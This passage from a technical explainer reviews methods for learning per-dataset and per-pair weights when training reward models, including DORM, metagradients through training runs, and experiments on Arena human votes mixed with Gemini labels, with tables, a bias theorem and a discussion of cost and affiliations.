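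The table gives accuracy on RewardBench and the win rate of a policy trained with DORM's labels against policies trained with each alternative's labels. All the policies were 7-billion-parameter Mistral models trained by DPO on the same UltraFeedback pairs.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | DORM policy's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.3 | 61.2% |
| Starting weights only | 86.4 | 58.4% |
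| Bilevel weights without the starting guess | 89.1 | 56.9% |
| Full DORM | 90.2 | n/a |

Most of the gain comes from the outer loop. However, the copy that trains on the trusted set also learns from it directly, so the result reflects both better weights and ordinary training on good data. The researchers also used the trusted set to choose how to combine the 12 scores. If they did the same for the baselines, those models had already trained on the examples used for that choice. Another reward model judged the policies, so the win rates are indirect evidence of people's preferences.

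In this setup, adding 6,500 trusted examples improved accuracy as much as adding 50,000 ordinary ones. Accuracy rose from 90.2 to 91.5 when the trusted set grew from 3,500 to 10,000 examples, and also when the pool of ordinary examples grew from 50,000 to 100,000.

The learned weights didn't follow the split between human and synthetic data. Among the human-labelled datasets, HelpSteer2 rose from 0.26 to 0.32 while OpenAssistant2 fell from 0.13 to 0.07. The synthetic dataset Magpie rose from 0.22 to 0.31. A single weight for all human-labelled data would have given the best dataset the same weight as one of the worst. But the trusted set appears to have drawn equally on all five datasets, including Magpie, so that overlap may explain part of Magpie's rise.

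Zhang and colleagues also flipped labels at random in the training pool for a 3-billion-parameter reward model, keeping 10,000 trusted examples clean. DORM beat equal weights by 2.7 points with no flipped labels, 3.2 with 5,000 and 3.6 with 10,000. Its lead grew only slightly because DORM gives each dataset a single weight, which can't separate flipped labels from correct ones in the same dataset.

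*RewardBench* scores have since risen, and the paper acknowledges that 8-billion-parameter models trained on the 80,000 curated Skywork pairs score 93.1. It suggests that weighting and curation could work together.

### Gradients through a training run

Driss and colleagues give every pair its own weight and differentiate through many training steps. The gradient of the final loss on the trusted set with respect to the weights is called a metagradient. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, show how to compute it exactly. Training is a sequence of small calculations, so they can apply the chain rule backwards from the last step to the first.

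Memory is the obstacle, because the backward pass uses the model's state at every training step. At 128 pairs per step, one pass over 155,000 pairs takes about 1,215 steps. For a model with half a billion parameters, each state (the parameters and the optimizer's two running averages) takes about 6 gigabytes, so storing all of them would take about 7 terabytes. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves only a few states and recomputes the others by retraining from the nearest earlier saved state. If it splits training into ten parts and keeps splitting each part the same way, it stores around 30 states and runs the equivalent of about four trainings.

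Metagradients can be useless even when they are computed exactly. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training routines often give infinite or erratic metagradients, because a tiny change in the setup can change the course of training. They adjust the routine until the final loss changes smoothly with small changes in the setup.

To save computation, Driss and colleagues usually split a training run into ten segments. They train the reward model through one segment, measure its loss on the trusted set, differentiate back through that segment to update the weights, and then continue training on the next segment. After the tenth, they reset the model, keep the weights and begin again. The weights start at 1 and can't fall below 0. In several of the tests, each update moved a weight by a fixed 0.1. A pair appears in only one segment per run, so after ten such runs its weight must be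 between 0 and 2.

Earlier methods differentiated through a single step, as in the formula above. Driss and colleagues found that cutting training into segments that short significantly hurt the results, perhaps because a single step measures only a pair's immediate effect. The benefit of a useful pair may appear only after hundreds of steps. *DataRater*, a 2025 method for choosing training data for foundation models, also uses metagradients to estimate the value of each example.

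### Arena votes and Gemini labels together

The most relevant experiment uses the mixture of 45,000 human-labeled and 110,000 Gemini-labeled pairs from Arena. Gemini was prompted to choose the response that better met the user's needs, based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and, where it applied, creativity. It was told to return only the winner, so its labels were hard.

Driss and colleagues used 3,000 Arena pairs with difficult, specialised prompts, which Arena calls "Expert", as the trusted set and 547 others as the test set. They used another 100 pairs to decide when to stop adjusting the weights. They trained a reward model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, on the human pairs, on the Gemini pairs and on both, with and without learned weights, and measured the Bradley–Terry loss on the test pairs.

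With equal weights, the human pairs alone gave the lowest loss, the Gemini pairs alone did poorly, and the mixture fell in between, much as the pooled labels did in Google's summarization study. With learned weights, the mixture had the lowest loss of all, and the loss from the Gemini pairs alone was much closer to that from the human pairs.

Comparing the weighted mixture with the weighted human pairs is the fairest test of what the AI labels add, because both runs used the same 3,000 trusted pairs and differed only in the 110,000 Gemini pairs. The unweighted runs didn't use the trusted pairs, so the gain over equal weights also includes the value of 3,000 extra human labels on the right kind of prompt.

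Purely random errors in Gemini's labels would not explain why the unweighted mixture failed. If people flip 10% of labels, Gemini's 68% agreement with them implies a flip rate of 27%. Plain pooling should then match about 74,000 human labels, but it did no better than 45,000. Gemini's errors may instead follow patterns that the reward model learns from the pooled labels and that learned weights can partly offset. Measuring performance by loss may also have made pooling look worse. Random errors in this mixture would shrink a reward gap of 0.85 to 0.59, which would not change the ranking but would raise the loss on those pairs by about 0.007.

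The test set is also small, with 547 pairs, so the average loss has a standard error of about 0.013, although comparing models on the same pairs removes some of that noise. Driss and colleagues note that the losses on the trusted and test pairs didn't fall together for the mixture, which they interpret as a sign of some overfitting.

The experiment doesn't include the simplest alternative, a single weight for all the Gemini pairs, tuned on the same 3,000 trusted pairs. That baseline matters because a well-chosen fixed ratio matched the adaptive method in Frankel and colleagues' ablation. Without it, the result shows that equal weighting made poor use of the AI labels, but not that each pair needed its own weight.

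### Science and coding questions

Learned weights had a large effect when the trusted set covered subjects that the pool barely covered. Driss and colleagues trained on all 155,000 human Arena pairs and used 6,796 trusted pairs on science, mathematics and coding, with another 6,796 for testing. The trusted labels came from qualified annotators or from checks of mathematical correctness. With equal weights, the test loss was 0.663, barely below the 0.693 of a model that scores every response the same, so the model had learned almost nothing about technical answers from the Arena votes. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.557, and it fell almost steadily with each pass through the pool.

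Some of the improvement may come from discounting careless votes, and some from giving more influence to Arena pairs about technical questions. The same ambiguity affects the Expert test, where a Gemini pair may gain weight because its label is good or because its prompt is difficult.

Driss and colleagues isolated the effect of careless votes more clearly by mixing 10,000 pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users into the human pairs. Weighting all pairs equally harmed the reward model, especially when there were few human pairs. With learned weighting, the weights of the flagged pairs gradually fell during training, and the loss almost always returned to its level without those pairs.

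They also compared learned weights with attribution-based selection, which scores each pair by its estimated contribution to the trusted loss and keeps only the highest-scoring pairs. Like Skywork's filter, it gives every pair a weight of 0 or 1. The table shows results for three such methods on the 155,000 human pairs, using the technical trusted set.

| Method | Test loss, keeping 10% of pairs | Test loss, keeping 90% | Labels favouring the shorter answer in the kept 10% |
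|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 1.739 | 0.643 | 80.6% |
| Influence functions | 1.764 | 0.627 | 57.2% |
| TRAK | 1.023 | 0.619 | 45.3% |

Learned weights reached 0.578 with every pair kept, and they beat the best selection method on three other pools by 0.025 to 0.033. Strict selection produced reward models that did worse than chance. In the full pool, 40.3% of labels favoured the shorter answer, and TracIn's strictest selection doubled that share. A reward model trained on that selection could learn to prefer short answers and then do very badly on every pair where the longer answer is preferred. Driss and colleagues suggest this as a plausible cause of the poor results but did not test it directly.

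### Trusted pairs for weighting or for training

A developer with a few thousand good human pairs could train on them instead of using them as a trusted set. Driss and colleagues tested the options with 33,000 Arena pairs and budgets of about 1,700 to 6,796 technical pairs. At each budget, they compared training on all the technical pairs, using all of them as the trusted set, and reserving 250 for the trusted set while training on the rest. Reserving 250 gave the lowest test loss at every budget.

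The result suggests that a trusted set can be small, and that most good pairs are more useful to the reward model as training data. It is less clear whether learned weights beat training on the cheap labels first and the good ones last. Driss and colleagues list that sequence among their baselines, but they describe the alternative in this experiment only as "ordinary training". If the technical pairs were pooled with the rest at equal weight, they made up only 17% of the pool even at the full budget. Raising that share, or training on those pairs last at a suitable learning rate, might have closed some of the gap.

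Their theory supports learned weights more directly. It considers linear regression in which each input has two main features and very many weak ones, and the correct answer depends only on the first main feature. Half the labels in the pool are correct, and the others are off by $\delta$ in a direction that follows the second main feature. This is a simple version of a judge that rewards length.

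A model trained on the whole pool gives the irrelevant feature a coefficient of about $0.4\delta$, and a larger pool doesn't shrink it. Fine-tuning on $n'$ trusted examples leaves an expected squared error of at least

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + n'}\right)^2 \delta^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the combined strength of the weak features. There are more features than examples, so fine-tuning can fit the trusted examples partly through the weak features instead of unlearning the bias. The earlier example of a reward model that memorises a human pair and still favours long answers works the same way.

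The alternative in the theorem uses the trusted examples to pick a subset of less than half the pool and trains only on that subset. Its error falls to zero as the pool grows, because the pool has enough correct examples to fill the subset and the trusted set only has to distinguish between models that differ in two coefficients. Four trusted examples are enough for that.

The size of the advantage depends on how scarce trusted labels are. With $\lambda = 1$ and four trusted examples, the guaranteed error after fine-tuning is $0.0064\delta^2$, compared with $0.16\delta^2$ before it. With 250 examples, it is about $0.0000025\delta^2$, which is negligible in practice. The theorem assumes a search over every possible subset, and Driss and colleagues say it doesn't show that metagradients would find the best one. A companion result shows that choosing examples can help even when every label is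 correct, if the trusted set covers a different mix of inputs from the pool, but this advantage over training on the full pool disappears when the mix is the same.

The theorem supports using learned weights when a bias is widespread, correct labels are plentiful and there are very few trusted labels. A developer with thousands of trusted pairs would need an experiment to decide whether to use learned weights.

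### A weighting rule computed from the text

A list of 155,000 weights is useless for pairs that arrive later. Driss and colleagues therefore also learn a rule that computes a weight from the text. A ready-made embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, turns the prompt and each response into 1,536 numbers. The rule multiplies the resulting 4,608 numbers by learned coefficients, adds a constant and passes the sum through a function that keeps the weight positive:

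$$w_i = \log\bigl(1 + e^{\,a \cdot \phi_i + b}\bigr)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the list of 4,608 numbers, and the outer loop learns $a$ and $b$. With 45,000 human pairs and up to 2,000 technical ones in the pool, the rule reached about the same loss as separate weights, with a tenth as many learned parameters.

The rule also transferred to larger models. The researchers learned it with the half-billion-parameter reward model and applied it unchanged to models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained in a single weighted pass. All three did better than models of the same size trained with equal weights. The improvement held when the researchers applied the rule to the full set of 155,000 human pairs, most of which they had not used to learn it. A developer could therefore run the outer loop only once, on a small model.

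The embeddings that the rule takes as input don't show who labelled each pair. In the Arena mixture, the human and Gemini pairs are random draws from the same pool, so the rule could not give one source more weight than the other. It could still correct a bias that both sources share if the preferred response's embedding always comes before the rejected one's, because the order would show which response was preferred. Adding a number that identifies the source would let the rule learn source weights that vary by subject, such as a higher weight for Gemini's labels on chemistry than on poetry. Driss and colleagues tested the rule on technical questions and on ranking chatbots, not on the Arena mixture.

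### Overfitting and errors in the trusted set

The outer loop can overfit the trusted set. When the researchers gave each pair its own weight, they fitted 155,000 weights to 3,000 Expert pairs. The first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones raised it while lowering the trusted loss. The researchers used 100 separate pairs to decide when to stop, but the average loss on that many pairs has a standard error of about 0.03, as large as some of the differences between methods. DORM learns only five weights, so it is much less likely to overfit, but it can't weight examples within a dataset differently.

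Errors in the trusted labels also affect the weights. If the trusted annotators prefer long answers, the outer loop gives more weight to labels in the pool that favour length, and the result will look like an improvement on test pairs labelled by similar people. Zhang and colleagues list the quality of their trusted set as a main limitation, but argue that the set is small enough to label carefully.

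A single trusted set also fixes one balance between goals such as helpfulness and safety. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) uses a separate validation set for each of a reward model's goals and gives each training dataset a weight. It searches for weights where no goal can improve without another getting worse, and the developer then states which goals matter more.

Qu and colleagues try to learn the weights without trusted labels. Their outer loop translates a prompt from English to Chinese and back, then adjusts the weights until the model prefers the same response for both versions. On summarization and dialogue data with randomly flipped labels, the method beat several other versions of DPO, mostly at medium and high flip rates. However, checking for consistency is unlikely to expose a systematic error. A model that always prefers the longer answer is consistent, because the translation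 changes only the prompt.

### Cost and the choice of yardstick

Metagradients take a lot of compute even for small models. On a pool of 77,000 human pairs, Driss and colleagues needed about 58 GPU-hours with a half-billion-parameter model to match or beat every method they tried that used less compute. DORM's 12-billion-parameter model, 24 times larger, took about 166 GPU-hours for three epochs over 50,000 examples. DORM has an easier problem, because it learns five weights rather than 77,000, but the difference in compute explains why it matters to learn weights on a small model and transfer them to larger ones. The largest reward model in the Arena experiments had 7 billion parameters. It is unclear whether the weights would suit much larger models, which may already have learned what the small model had to find in the data.

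Nearly all the Arena results measure test loss, which depends on both which response the model prefers and how well its confidence matches the labels. The exception is a test of how well reward models rank chatbots. The outer loop can optimize any differentiable quantity, so the researchers had it increase the agreement between the chatbot rankings from the reward model's average scores and from users' votes. The inner loop still used the Bradley–Terry loss. Over nine splits that held out different chatbots, the median rank correlation was 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with weights learned from the Bradley–Terry loss and 0.95 with weights learned from the ranking itself. In a separate test, training the reward model directly on the ranking did worse than equal weights (0.325 against 0.541).

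Ranking chatbots is a different task from scoring one policy's responses during reinforcement learning. LMArena, which runs the Arena site, suggests judging reward models by accuracy if they will be used for training and by rank correlation if they will be used to evaluate models. The company can use the ranking result itself, because it trains reward models that vote on new chatbots before enough people have done so. Four of the seven researchers behind the Arena experiments list LMArena as an affiliation, and the other three list Hiddenweights. LMArena also supplied the training pairs, the bot flags and the Expert set. These ties don't make the results wrong, but every dataset in the mixture experiment came from one provider with a stake in the method, and a repeat on another company's human labels would be more convincing.

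Driss and colleagues did not train a policy against any of their reward models. The link between accuracy and policy quality was weak in Google's study, so a drop in loss from 0.66 to 0.56 might change a chatbot a lot or hardly at all. DORM's policy test is more relevant to developers, but people did not judge the results. The missing experiment is to build two reward models with the same trusted pairs, one with learned weights and one with a tuned source weight, then train a policy against each and have people compare the responses.
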